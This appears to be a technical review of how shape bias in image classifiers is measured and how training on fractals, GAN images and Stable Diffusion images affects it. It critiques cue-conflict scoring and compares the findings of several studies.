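Kim and colleagues re-examined the cue-conflict images to test whether their shape and texture cues are separate. A texture made from a crowd of bottles contains many small bottle outlines, so a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised a shape. For each class, the researchers compared how often models recognised the texture in cue-conflict images with how often they recognised plain silhouettes and edge drawings. The two rates were correlated, which suggests that the textures contain shape information.

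When 22 people had to name both the shape class and the texture class in each cue-conflict image, they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. The human shape bias of 96% may therefore be partly due to people's difficulty identifying the textures.

Restricting the answers to 16 preselected classes also has a large effect. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 categories, the average share of answers matching the shape fell from 20% to 4%, and the share matching the texture fell from 30% to 21%. Most of the shape answers in the 16-class test were therefore not the networks' first choices from the full set.

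REFINED-BIAS, a replacement for the cue-conflict test, shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It has 6,000 pictures in 20 classes, ten with a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass, and ten with a distinctive surface, such as the strawberry. For a shape picture, a program isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture picture, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly.

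The score uses the rank of the correct label among all 1,000 categories:

sensitivity = average of (1 / rank of the correct label)

A correct answer scores 1 if the model ranks it first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Shape and texture sensitivity are measured separately, so a model can score high on both or low on both. A preference score can still be calculated by dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two.

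The table shows five versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in training. Adversarial training means training the network on pictures with tiny pixel changes chosen to fool it, until the changes no longer fool it.

| Training | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.2% | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| Stylized and ordinary ImageNet | 36.6% | 0.725 | 0.514 |
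| The same, then ordinary ImageNet | 22.9% | 0.680 | 0.537 |
| Modern recipe with mixed and altered pictures | 20.5% | 0.831 | 0.674 |
| Strong adversarial | 73.8% | 0.429 | 0.503 |

On the old score, the adversarially trained network is by far the most shape-biased of the five, yet it is the worst at recognising shapes and slightly better with textures. Kim and colleagues found the same mismatch across 12 adversarially trained networks, whose cue-conflict scores rose significantly although their preference on the new pictures did not change. Similarly, when they stored networks' numbers at lower precision, from 32 bits down to 2, the old shape bias rose while ImageNet accuracy and both sensitivities fell.

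The third row covers a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet. After fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, its cue-conflict score returned almost to the ordinary level, but the network still recognised outlines considerably better than one that had never trained on stylized pictures.

One problem with REFINED-BIAS is that it uses white contours on black, which Geirhos and colleagues moved away from because networks trained on photographs handle such drawings badly. Kim and colleagues reduced the difficulty by choosing easily recognised classes, but when they tried less distinctive ones, the effect of shape-focused training disappeared (p = 0.92). Another problem is that the two cues never appear in the same image, so the preference score compares success on some objects, such as hourglasses, with success on others, such as strawberries.

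Their main argument for the new test is that it detects a shift towards shape after training methods that are expected to cause one. In the same comparison, the triplet test and the suppression test of Burgert and colleagues did not detect this shift. This supports the new test only as far as those expectations are right.

### Recognising the whole object

A network might recognise a contour drawing or a masked image from a single part, so these images don't establish whether it uses the arrangement of the whole object. Doshi and colleagues built a test for this from visual anagrams. They used a diffusion model to produce 16 square tiles that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so a network cannot distinguish them from the tiles alone.

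The test has 72 pairs and nine possible animals. A model's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs for which it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would score about 1.2%.

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Networks restricted to small patches scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that clues at the joins between tiles are not enough to identify the answer. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on pictures and captions, scored 77.8%, although the two had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet. The best models came close to the human score.

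Stylized training and adversarial training both raised the ordinary shape bias sharply but had little or no effect on this score. This fits the weak result of a stylized ResNet-50 on IllusionBench. Doshi and colleagues traced which pixels influenced a stylized ResNet-50 and found small, richly textured fragments more often than whole objects.

Across all 86 models, the correlation between the anagram score and shape bias was 0.64. The anagram score predicted accuracy on noisy pictures better than shape bias did (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.62). However, the anagram test uses only nine animals, all painted by one generator in black on grey, so a network trained on photographs could fail because of the painting style as well as the arrangement.

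### What defenders of the original test can answer

Burgert and colleagues disagree with the original paper less than their title suggests. They argue that texture bias is not a fixed property of convolutional networks, but Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to the ImageNet photographs and removed most of it by changing the training set. Geirhos and colleagues also noted in 2018 that many of the cue-conflict images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

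People saw the same elephant skin across the whole frame as the networks did and still chose the cat, so the difference between people and networks on these images is real. Its cause is still unknown. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from its surroundings, which would be a weakness even if it is not a preference for texture.

The icons are harder to defend, because their outlines may have encouraged participants to answer by shape. Geirhos and colleagues can reply that participants told to follow shape gave almost the same answers as those given the neutral instruction, and that those told to follow texture still largely chose shape. But all of these participants used the same icons. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with words, but their pictures contained no cue conflict, so their experiment does not show whether the icons influenced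 the original answers.

Geirhos and colleagues had also tested networks on silhouettes filled with texture on a white background. The networks still showed a texture bias, though a weaker one. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference from their own result to contours inside the object, such as the edge of a leg, which a masked style-transfer image keeps and a filled silhouette loses. Geirhos and colleagues considered the filled silhouettes much harder to interpret.

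The best defence of the cue-conflict test is that it shows how a network responds to misleading texture, which removing texture does not. A network can lose little when texture is removed and still be misled by the texture of a sofa in zebra print. Cue conflict is therefore the more relevant test for mistakes on objects with unusual surfaces, although in a real room the zebra print would cover only the sofa. The images with the object on a landscape are probably the closest match, and on these the ordinary ResNet-50 split its answers almost evenly, with 55.2% by shape.

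### Comparing two models

A cue-conflict score can still show which of two models more often follows the shape when a strong texture from another class fills the picture. Both models need the same images and the same scoring, and they should miss about equally often. Doshi and colleagues likewise consider the score valuable for comparing preferences, but not sufficient evidence of good shape recognition.

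A score can rise because a model gives more shape answers or only because it gives fewer texture answers, and the counts of each show which happened. When Wolff and Wolff masked the background, shape answers increased. When they shrank the object to quarter size, the score rose only because texture answers fell. Models with similar scores can also differ in ability. The ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained with a modern recipe are within two points of each other on the old score, but their shape sensitivities are 0.563 and 0.831.

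Geirhos and colleagues selected source pictures that networks trained on photographs could classify, so comparing a model trained on generated images with one trained on photographs needs another check. Testing both models on the source pictures, then on the conflict images with and without background texture, would distinguish a change in the cue a model relies on from a general loss of accuracy. The score applies only to models that label whole pictures. For networks that label every pixel, researchers use a cue-decomposition score instead.

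## Networks trained on abstract GAN images and fractals

The usual cue-conflict test needs a network that can label images as "cat" or "elephant", which a network trained only on abstract pictures cannot do. In *Harnessing Synthetic Datasets*, Benarous, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2023) instead calculated shape bias from the network's internal responses. They trained networks on six sets of generated pictures, none of which shows a real object, and shape bias fell during training on all six.

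### Six sets of pictures without objects

One set consists of fractals, patterns that repeat at different scales, as in snowflakes and ferns. It follows the method in *Pre-training without Natural Images* (Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues, 2021). A program repeatedly applies a few simple geometric transformations to a point and draws the places the point visits. Each random choice of transformations defines a category, and small changes such as rotation produce the variants within it. According to their appendix, Benarous and colleagues made 125,000 pictures, 1,000 in each of 125 categories, but their main text gives 95,000 for every set.

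Four more sets come from StyleGANv2, a GAN whose generator turns random numbers into a picture through a stack of convolutional layers. It is usually trained on photographs, but Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, left it untrained and drew the generator's weights at random in four ways. Each row after the first builds on the row above it.

| Set | Setup of the generator | Look of the pictures |
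|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-Random | Standard starting weights, with the generator's noise inputs switched off | Smooth, with little high-frequency detail |
| StyleGAN-High-freq | Noise inputs with the statistics of natural images, and small edge-like filters | Fine detail spread evenly across the picture |
| StyleGAN-Sparse | Noise concentrated in some regions, and a random offset in each layer | Uneven detail without clear structure |
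| StyleGAN-Oriented | The same filter reused across a layer's outputs | Visible lines and directions |

The sixth set also comes from a StyleGANv2, but this one was trained. Its training images came from Shaders-21k, which was made with 21,000 short graphics programs collected in *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning* (2022). None of the five GAN generators was trained on photographs.

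Networks can still learn useful features from abstract GAN images and fractals. Baradad and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on 1.3 million images of each kind, froze it, and trained a simple classifier on its responses to ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 38.1% with the network trained on StyleGAN-Oriented images and 23.9% with the one trained on fractals, compared with 67.5% for a network trained on ImageNet photographs and 4.4% for an untrained one.

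### The nearest-neighbour shape bias

Benarous and colleagues used pictures of 64 × 64 pixels and three networks for the six sets: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer that divides each picture into an 8 × 8 grid of patches. The GAN pictures have no labels, so the networks learned by self-supervision, in which the training task comes from the pictures themselves. The program takes two random crops, a and b, from each picture and trains the network to give them similar internal responses, while keeping them unlike crops from other pictures. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

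loss = −log [ exp(s(a, b) / 0.5) / sum over k of exp(s(a, k) / 0.5) ]

Here s is the similarity between two crops' responses, and k runs over all the other crops in the batch, including b. The loss is small when a resembles b much more than any other crop. The fractals do have categories, but it is unclear from the paper whether the networks learned from them.

To score a network, the researchers recorded its internal responses to the 1,200 cue-conflict images. For each image, they found the five others with the most similar responses. They then predicted the image's class twice by a vote among these neighbours, once using their shape labels and once using their texture labels.

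nearest-neighbour shape bias = images classified correctly by shape / images classified correctly by shape or texture

The values from this formula can't be compared with the usual percentages, even though the formula looks the same, because here an image can be correct in both votes. For example, a cat with elephant skin has four companion images that pair the same two classes. If they are its nearest neighbours, the image is correct by both shape and texture. If 400 images are correct by shape, 600 by texture, and 200 of these by both, then 800 images are correct at least once, so the shape bias is 50% and the texture bias is 75%.

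A network can also find the right neighbours without recognising categories such as cats, often by matching two copies of the same outline or patch of texture. Each object picture appears in seven or eight of the 1,200 images on average, and each texture picture in 25. Because each texture has more copies, the method probably favours texture, and a network that scores 40% with this method might score quite differently in the usual test.

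### Results on the six sets

Benarous and colleagues plotted their scores without listing the values, so their results mainly show how the image sets rank and whether scores rose or fell. They first trained networks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Shape bias rose during training for every combination of architecture and training method except ResNets trained by self-supervision. The ResNets scored higher than the transformers, the opposite of what Tartaglini and colleagues found with their triplets.

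Networks trained on the synthetic sets started with a higher shape bias than those trained on Tiny ImageNet, but it then fell. Benarous and colleagues argue that self-supervision can't explain the fall, because the transformer's shape bias rose when it trained by self-supervision on photographs. That argument only covers the transformer, since the shape bias of the other two networks, both ResNets, did not rise with self-supervision on photographs.

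The random changes to the training pictures also differed. Tiny ImageNet pictures were randomly cropped, colour-distorted and blurred, as in the self-supervised method SimCLR, while the fractals were only cropped and flipped. Hermann and colleagues found that adding SimCLR's changes to ordinary labelled training on ImageNet raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.9% to 40.4%, so some of the gap between photographs and fractals may come from this difference.

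StyleGAN-Random gave the highest shape bias, followed by the fractals and the shader set. Among the other three sets, those that looked more like natural images scored higher. Benarous and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN-Random came first because its pictures are the smoothest, so the networks had little texture to learn. Baradad and colleagues' measurements support this, since StyleGAN-Random was the set whose balance of coarse and fine detail fell outside the range of natural images.

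A high score did not lead to high accuracy. The researchers trained each network on a synthetic set, froze it, replaced its last layers and trained the new layers for two passes through Tiny ImageNet. Networks trained on the shader pictures were the most accurate on real photographs, and those trained on StyleGAN-Random did not stand out.

Benarous and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 and the transformer on 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the pictures in each set. On Tiny ImageNet, shape bias rose with more pictures. On the four synthetic sets, it barely changed. The highest score came at 25% for the fractals and at 5% for StyleGAN-Sparse. For the shader set and StyleGAN-Random, it came with the full set, but the scores at 25% were only about 0.5% and 1.1% lower, respectively. The researchers concluded that the networks kept relying on similar, "mainly texture-based" cues, and that the sets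 lacked diversity of shape.

### Whether the score measures diversity

Benarous and colleagues propose using shape bias to estimate how diverse a dataset is. They reason that networks learn simple, coarse patterns first and fine texture later, when they start to memorise their training pictures. Adding pictures should delay memorisation only if the new ones differ from the old. Shape bias should therefore rise with the number of pictures in a diverse set and stay flat in a repetitive one.

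The data support this only weakly. Tiny ImageNet is the one set where the score rose, and the researchers assumed it was diverse without measuring it. It also differs from the other sets because it consists of photographs and had different changes applied during training. The shader set, which they call "supposedly the most diverse" of the six, had a curve nearly as flat as the rest. Perhaps 5% of the output of any of these generators already contains most of what the generator can produce. That would fit the researchers' reading, but then the test couldn't rank the generators.

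The level of the score is an even worse guide, since StyleGAN-Random ranks first even though Benarous and colleagues suspect that this set lacks diversity. The amount of texture in the images explains that result better.

Baradad and colleagues had measured diversity more directly. They passed 50,000 pictures from each of their sets through an existing image network and calculated how large a region the responses covered. They also estimated recall, the share of the real test photographs that resemble something in the generated set. Recall had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy on photographs across their sets, and sets that covered a larger region tended to have higher recall. Comparing these two measures with shape bias, set by set, would be a fair test of the proposal, but Benarous and colleagues did not do this. They wanted to avoid measures that depend on a network trained on other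 pictures. Their own score also depends on such networks, though, because Geirhos and colleagues had filtered the source pictures with ImageNet-trained networks.

### A citation with the wrong conclusion

Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, found that models trained on images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, tended towards shape. They cite Benarous and colleagues for "a similar result" with StyleGANv2 images, and take their own result to mean that synthetic data is diverse in shape. However, Benarous and colleagues found that their networks lost shape bias during training, and they attributed this to a lack of shape diversity in their data.

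Singh and colleagues also suggest that their generated images may have too little texture variety, which pushes networks towards shape. This resembles the explanation for StyleGAN-Random, though that explanation applies to only one of the six sets. The citation is also not evidence about GAN pictures of real objects, because none of these generators had learned to generate them.

### Photograph-like GAN images

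There appears to be no published cue-conflict score for a classifier trained only on photograph-like GAN images, such as those from BigGAN or StyleGAN. Researchers have trained such classifiers, but they measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether a classifier relies on shape or texture. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) trained a classifier on images from BigGAN-deep, which can generate all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tested it on real photographs. Its top-1 accuracy was 27.9% lower than that of a classifier trained on the original data. In *This dataset does not exist*, Besnier, Jain and colleagues (2019) attributed the drop to BigGAN's images being less varied than photographs. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) also used BigGAN images for training and reported accuracy on ObjectNet, a difficult set of real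 photographs.

Hermann and colleagues reported a shape bias of 31.9% for BigBiGAN, a network trained alongside a GAN, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But the part of BigBiGAN they tested had learned from real photographs.

In the closest experiment, from *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of photographs and composite GAN images. They built the image generator from three copies of BigGAN, one each for an object's outline, its surface and the background. Each copy can receive a different class, so one picture might have the outline of an ostrich, the surface of a strawberry and an underwater background. The ResNet-50 had three output layers, or heads, each trained to predict the class of one component.

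| Training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 21.4% |
| With composites, shape head | 54.8% |
| With composites, texture head | 16.7% |
| With composites, background head | 22.9% |

The three heads share the rest of the network and were trained on the same images, so the differences between them come from the labels. Adding GAN images does not by itself make a network favour shape or texture. The three heads' combined prediction was 74.0% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for ordinary training.

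Two groups repeated the experiment in 2022 on a subset of about 35,000 ImageNet photographs. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*, reproduced the pattern, with 49.1%, 20.5% and 25.7% for the shape, texture and background heads. Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, found no gain, with 47.0% for the shape head and 48.1% for the baseline. Their baseline is more than twice the usual figure for a ResNet-50, so their scoring or training probably differed. Their network trained with composites also classified only 11.4% of test photographs correctly, so its 47.0% may mostly reflect guessing.

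Bagad and colleagues also trained classifiers on GAN images alone, using handwritten digits. In the training pictures, each colour or texture almost always went with a particular digit. In the test pictures, colours and textures were random, so only shape identified the digit. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Training pictures | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
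|---|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 37.6% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| Ordinary GAN images | 32.5% | 10.6% | 11.2% |
| Composites with mixed classes | 92.3% | 86.5% | 81.4% |

The classifiers trained on ordinary GAN images failed in the same way as those trained on the originals, presumably because the GAN had reproduced the link between texture and digit. The effect on ImageNet classes could be quite different, because photographs are harder to classify by texture than these digits and GANs tend to get the fine detail of photographs wrong.

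## Classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion images

The GANs in the previous experiments produced abstract patterns, composites or digits. Stable Diffusion can draw most ImageNet classes, so researchers can give the standard cue-conflict test to a classifier trained on its images. In 2024, Singh and colleagues tested four models trained on synthetic images. Two of them had a higher shape bias than a comparable model trained on real images (56% against 34%, and 58% against 47%). The other two did not.

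Generators tend to leave artefacts in high-frequency detail, GANs more so than diffusion models. Singh and colleagues therefore wanted to know whether training on generated images biases a network towards texture rather than shape.

### The four models and how they learned

SynResNet50, from *Fake It Till You Make It* (Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues, 2023), is a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million generated images, about as many as ImageNet has. Each prompt combined a class name with its parent category in WordNet and a random place, so a prompt might read "tench, cyprinid fish inside aquarium". The parent category helps the generator draw the right thing. With class names alone, some pictures for "walking stick", an insect, showed ordinary sticks, and some for "green mamba", a snake, showed a car of that name. The parent category also caused a few errors. WordNet lists the shih-tzu under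 "toy dog", and many of the pictures showed dog-shaped toys.

SynViT-B is a vision transformer from *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), trained on images generated from prompts that contained only the class name. Singh and colleagues give the number of training images as about 1 million in one place and 16 million in another. The 16 million figure fits the model's 51% accuracy, since the version trained on 1 million images reached only 44%.

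SynCLR learned without class labels. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data*, used a language model to write captions and an image generator to make several pictures for each. They trained the network on 600 million of these pictures to respond similarly to those that shared a caption. This training gives the network no outputs for classes such as "cat" or "elephant", so Singh and colleagues added a classification layer and trained it on real ImageNet photographs. SynCLR's results in the cue-conflict test therefore depend partly on real data.

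SynCLIP is a CLIP model that Fan and colleagues trained on captions from LAION-400M, a collection of pictures and captions from the web, with the original pictures replaced by images that Stable Diffusion generated from those captions. Singh and colleagues instead say that a language model wrote the captions, but Fan and colleagues' account is probably right because they trained the model. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class, so SynCLIP needed no training on ImageNet photographs.

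The comparison models trained on real images came pretrained from public libraries. DINOv2, MoCo v3 and MAE were trained on photographs without labels and have the same kind of ImageNet classification layer as SynCLR. The table gives each model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and its shape bias.

| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million photographs | 80.1% | 21% |
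| SynResNet50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 19% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million photographs | 76.8% | 34% |
| SynViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0% | 56% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million photographs | 84.5% | 51% |
| MoCo v3 | 1.2 million photographs | 76.7% | 48% |
| MAE | 1.2 million photographs | 67.6% | 29% |
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.5% | 46% |
| CLIP | 400 million photographs | 68.3% | 47% |
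| SynCLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1% | 58% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that synthetic-trained models "tend to be more shape-biased than texture-biased", but in the table this holds for only two of the four. SynResNet50 chose texture over shape in about four of every five answers that matched either cue, about as often as an ordinary ResNet-50 does.

SynCLR is the only model trained on generated images that is about as accurate as its rivals, so misses are less likely to distort its score. Its shape bias was slightly lower than that of MoCo v3 and DINOv2. The classification layer may have lowered its score, because training on ImageNet photographs can make a model rely more on texture. Gavrikov and colleagues report that a large CLIP model's shape bias fell from 59.8% to 32.1% after fine-tuning on ImageNet. However, training one added layer changes a model less than fine-tuning does,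 and SynCLR's rivals also had a layer trained this way. The result suggests that training on 600 million generated pictures gave SynCLR no particular advantage in shape bias, but a version with a classification layer trained on generated pictures would be a better test.

### The wording of the prompts

Fan and colleagues had trained a whole series of ViT-B networks on Stable Diffusion images, with different prompts and different numbers of pictures. Singh and colleagues measured the shape bias of twelve of them. The prompts came in three kinds:

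- Class names alone, such as "tench".
- Captions, such as "Tench, a man holding a fish". An image-captioning program wrote these from real ImageNet photographs.
- CLIP templates, a list of 80 phrases such as "a photo of the large tench". OpenAI had published the list for testing CLIP.

| Prompts | 1 million images | 4 million | 8 million | 16 million | Accuracy at 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
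| Class names | 39% | 55% | 56% | 56% | 51% |
| Captions | 33% | 42% | 47% | 45% | 60% |
| CLIP templates | 57% | 71% | 71% | 69% | 55% |

With the same generator and network, shape bias differs by 24 points between training on images generated from captions and from CLIP templates, at both 1 million and 16 million images. This gap is larger than the 22-point gap between SynViT-B and the ViT-B trained on photographs. The claim that training on diffusion images raises shape bias is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompts. With captions and 1 million images, the network scored 33%, almost the same as the ViT-B trained on photographs.

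Prompt wording matters much less at test time than in training. Gavrikov and colleagues gave EVA01-CLIP-g/14, a large CLIP-type model, three versions of the text for each class, and its shape bias stayed between 66.0% and 66.4%. A second model's shape bias changed by less than two points. Prompts probably have a large effect in training because they change the generated images.

One likely reason for the high scores with CLIP templates is that OpenAI's list includes drawings, paintings, sculptures, tattoos, embroidery and origami as well as photographs. An embroidered tench has the outline of the fish but none of its scales. Mixing such images into every class would weaken the link between texture and label, much as Stylized-ImageNet does with paintings. Images generated from the captions should be closer to ordinary photographs in content and surface, because the captions describe real ImageNet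 photographs.

Measurements in a 2023 preprint by Fan and colleagues fit this account. The researchers calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard estimate of how much a set of pictures differs from a set of real photographs. The distance from ImageNet was 2.45 for pictures made from captions, 2.59 for those made from class names and 3.44 for those made from the 80 templates. The shape bias of classifiers trained on these pictures follows the same order.

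Fan and colleagues also tested their networks on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet objects, and on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs. Sketches show little of an object's texture, and accuracy on them counts the misses that the shape-bias formula leaves out. All the networks in the table are ViT-Bs trained on 1 million images with the same settings.

| Training images | Shape bias | Accuracy on sketches | Accuracy on new photographs |
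|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Not reported | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| Generated from captions | 33% | 19.5% | 45.3% |
| Generated from class names | 39% | 23.0% | 39.1% |
| Generated from CLIP templates | 57% | 33.5% | 40.4% |

The networks trained on synthetic images rank in the same order on sketches as on shape bias. The network trained with CLIP templates beat the one trained on photographs at recognising sketches, although it was 26 points worse on new photographs. This is the study's best evidence that prompts can change how well a network uses shape. But some of the templates ask for sketches and drawings, so the network may have practised on pictures like those in the test. Using only the photograph templates would separate the two explanations, and nobody appears to have tried this.

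### More images and more training

SynViT-B was trained on 16 million images and the real-trained ViT-B on 1.2 million. With class-name prompts, training on 1 million images gave a shape bias of 39%, only five points above the real-trained network. The other 17 points of the gap appeared as the training set grew, nearly all of them between 1 million and 4 million images.

Fan and colleagues trained for 95,000 steps on 1 million images and three times as long, 285,000 steps, on 4 million. Hermann and colleagues found that longer training alone raised shape bias, so the extra steps may account for part of the rise in SynViT-B's score. Benarous and colleagues used abstract images and saw almost no change in their own version of the score as the number of images grew.

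A fair comparison would train a network on 16 million photographs of the same 1,000 classes, but ImageNet doesn't have that many. A generator's ability to make more pictures is a real advantage, and a developer may not care whether the benefit comes from how the pictures look or how many there are, but the difference matters for explaining the score.

### Real, generated and mixed images in CLIP

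The CLIP models allow a closer comparison because Fan and colleagues trained versions on real and synthetic images with the same captions, network and settings. They also trained a mixed version, using either the real or the generated image at random for each caption. Singh and colleagues measured the models' shape bias at four training-set sizes, counted in captions.

| Training images | 64 million | 128 million | 256 million | 371 million | Accuracy at 371 million |
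|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 51% | 51% | 51% | 52% | 66% |
| Generated | 54% | 55% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Mixed | 54% | 51% | 56% | 60% | 66% |

SynCLIP, trained on 371 million generated images, had a shape bias of 58%, six points higher than a CLIP model trained on the same number of photographs. Its lead over the CLIP model from the public library, which scored 47%, was 11 points. Both of these CLIP models were trained on similar amounts of real web data, so the choice of real-trained baseline changes the result almost as much as the switch to generated images. The six-point gain is a quarter of the difference between caption and template prompts in the ViT-B series.

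The effect may still be real, since the synthetic version scored three to eight points higher than the real one at all four sizes. Singh and colleagues report a single value for each setup and don't give the variation between repeated training runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. The mixed version was eight points above the real one at 371 million and level with it at 128 million.

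Accuracy probably doesn't explain much of the difference in shape bias. The real version's accuracy rose from 55% to 66% as its training set grew, while its shape bias stayed at 51% or 52%. At the largest training set size, the mixed version had the same ImageNet accuracy as the real version but a shape bias of 60%.

### What the missing counts could hide

The supervised models differ much more in accuracy. SynViT-B classified 51% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the ViT-B trained on real images classified 77%. SynViT-B therefore probably chose neither the shape nor the texture class more often on conflict images, but Singh and colleagues report only the shape-bias ratio, not how many answers matched the shape, the texture or neither.

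Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise because a model gives more shape answers or because it gives fewer texture answers. If SynViT-B gave as many shape answers as the real-trained ViT-B but 60% fewer texture answers, its shape bias would rise from 34% to 56% without any improvement in recognising shapes. For the CLIP models, a fall of about a fifth in texture answers, with shape answers unchanged, would be enough to raise shape bias from 52% to 58%.

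Random guessing would give a shape bias of 50%, so it does not explain scores of 56% or 69%. Low accuracy does not reliably raise shape bias either, since SynResNet50 was the least accurate of all the models and had the lowest shape bias. The ViT-B networks trained on 1 million images generated from class names and from CLIP templates were almost equally accurate (44% and 45%), but their shape biases differed by 18 percentage points.

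Publishing the counts behind the shape-bias ratio would be an easy way to settle the remaining questions. Doshi and colleagues adjust the score for how accurately a model recognises shapes. The same adjustment would suit models trained on synthetic images, but it can't be calculated from the ratio alone.

Fan and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether these networks are worse at textures. They tested their CLIP models on the Describable Textures Dataset, which requires naming a texture from a list of 47. At 371 million images, the real version got 50.1% right, the synthetic version 41.5% and the mixed version 56.8%. Poorer texture recognition may therefore explain some of the synthetic version's shape bias. It can't easily explain the shape bias of the mixed version, which was the highest of the three even though that version was the best at naming textures. These results are only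 a rough guide, because naming a texture from a list is different from linking elephant skin to elephants.

### Differences in training recipe

Fan and colleagues trained a ViT-B on ImageNet photographs with the same settings as their synthetic-trained networks, and it would be the natural baseline for SynViT-B. Singh and colleagues instead compared SynViT-B with a ViT-B from a public library, and the two models probably differ in more than their training images. Fan and colleagues used strong augmentation, including blends of two training images, and such choices can change shape bias on their own.

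*How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) reports that a small vision transformer trained only on real photographs became much more shape-biased when its training included a consistency loss, which penalises a network for giving different answers to altered copies of the same picture. Adding random style transfer gave the highest shape-bias score. Among the models trained on real photographs that Singh and colleagues tested, the transformer DeiT scored 48% and ViT-B scored 34%, although both learned from 1.2 million photographs. Swin-B scored 22% and ConvNeXt 33%.

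The same problem affects the ResNets, possibly in the other direction. Sariyildiz and colleagues trained theirs on one large crop and eight small ones from each picture. In a trial with 100 classes, replacing standard augmentation with this recipe raised the accuracy of a network trained on synthetic images from 28.4% to 43.1% on real photographs. But Hermann and colleagues found that small crops tend to favour texture, so SynResNet50's score of 19% might partly reflect the crops, and its pictures could still have encouraged the use of shape.

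*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks trained on Tiny ImageNet mostly followed texture on conflict images, while networks that also learned from language shifted markedly towards shape. CLIP models learn from captions, which may be why even those trained on real images scored around 50%. SynCLIP's 58% is therefore best compared with the scores of other CLIP models, and is weak evidence about ordinary classifiers trained on generated images.

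### Varied shapes or too little texture

Singh and colleagues offered two explanations for the higher scores, varied shapes and too little variety in texture, but tested neither. They also did not measure either kind of variety in the training images.

A texture that rarely varies within a class predicts the label well, so it should encourage a network to rely on texture. Low texture variety could still reduce texture-based answers in the cue-conflict test if the network learned a narrow version of each texture and then failed to recognise the real ones in the test images. Its higher shape bias would then be misleading, because the network would depend on texture as much as before.

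Fan and colleagues' results partly test this. They froze their ViT-B networks and trained a new classifier on the networks' internal activations to name textures. The network trained on 1.3 million photographs reached 74.0% accuracy, and those trained on 16 million generated images reached between 72.6% and 73.8%, depending on the prompts. The networks trained on generated images had evidently learned enough about texture in general, so if they relied on it less, the reason is probably how they linked textures to object classes.

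The idea about varied shapes fits the data less well. Fan and colleagues estimated how varied the images in each class were from the spread of an existing network's responses to them. Caption prompts produced more varied images than class names did (0.757 against 0.718), but the networks trained on the caption images had a lower shape bias at every size. CLIP templates produced the most varied images (0.790) and the highest shape bias. Variety alone is therefore not enough to predict shape bias. These results don't rule the idea out, because the estimate mixes variety in shape with variety in texture, colour and background.

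The background may also affect the models' shape-bias scores, as it does for ordinary networks. Singh and colleagues measured how much accuracy each model lost when an object's background came from a different class instead of its own. SynViT-B lost 5.4 points and ViT-B 7.9, while SynCLIP lost 5.3 and CLIP 5.9. SynResNet50, however, lost more than ResNet-50, at 8.5 points against 5.7. In all three pairs, the model that lost less accuracy had the higher shape bias. Three pairs are too few to establish a link. Running the same models on conflict images with the background masked would test it directly, but Singh and colleagues did not do this.

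The higher shape bias did not make the models more robust to corrupted images. On photographs with ten kinds of corruption, SynViT-B kept 50% of its accuracy, compared with 70% for ViT-B, and SynCLIP kept 43%, compared with 67% for CLIP. Singh and colleagues suggest that real photographs already contain some noise and blur, so networks trained on them learn to handle it. This agrees with Mummadi and colleagues' finding that robustness depends more on the variety of the training images than on shape bias.

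### Other networks and newer generators

Singh and colleagues appear to have published the only cue-conflict scores for classifiers trained on diffusion images. Sariyildiz and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Tian and colleagues built the models that Singh and colleagues tested, but apparently reported only accuracy, not shape bias. Other well-known work on synthetic training, including StableRep (2023) and SynthCLIP (2024), also seems to omit shape bias, as does Bansal and Grover's *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023), which examined robustness.

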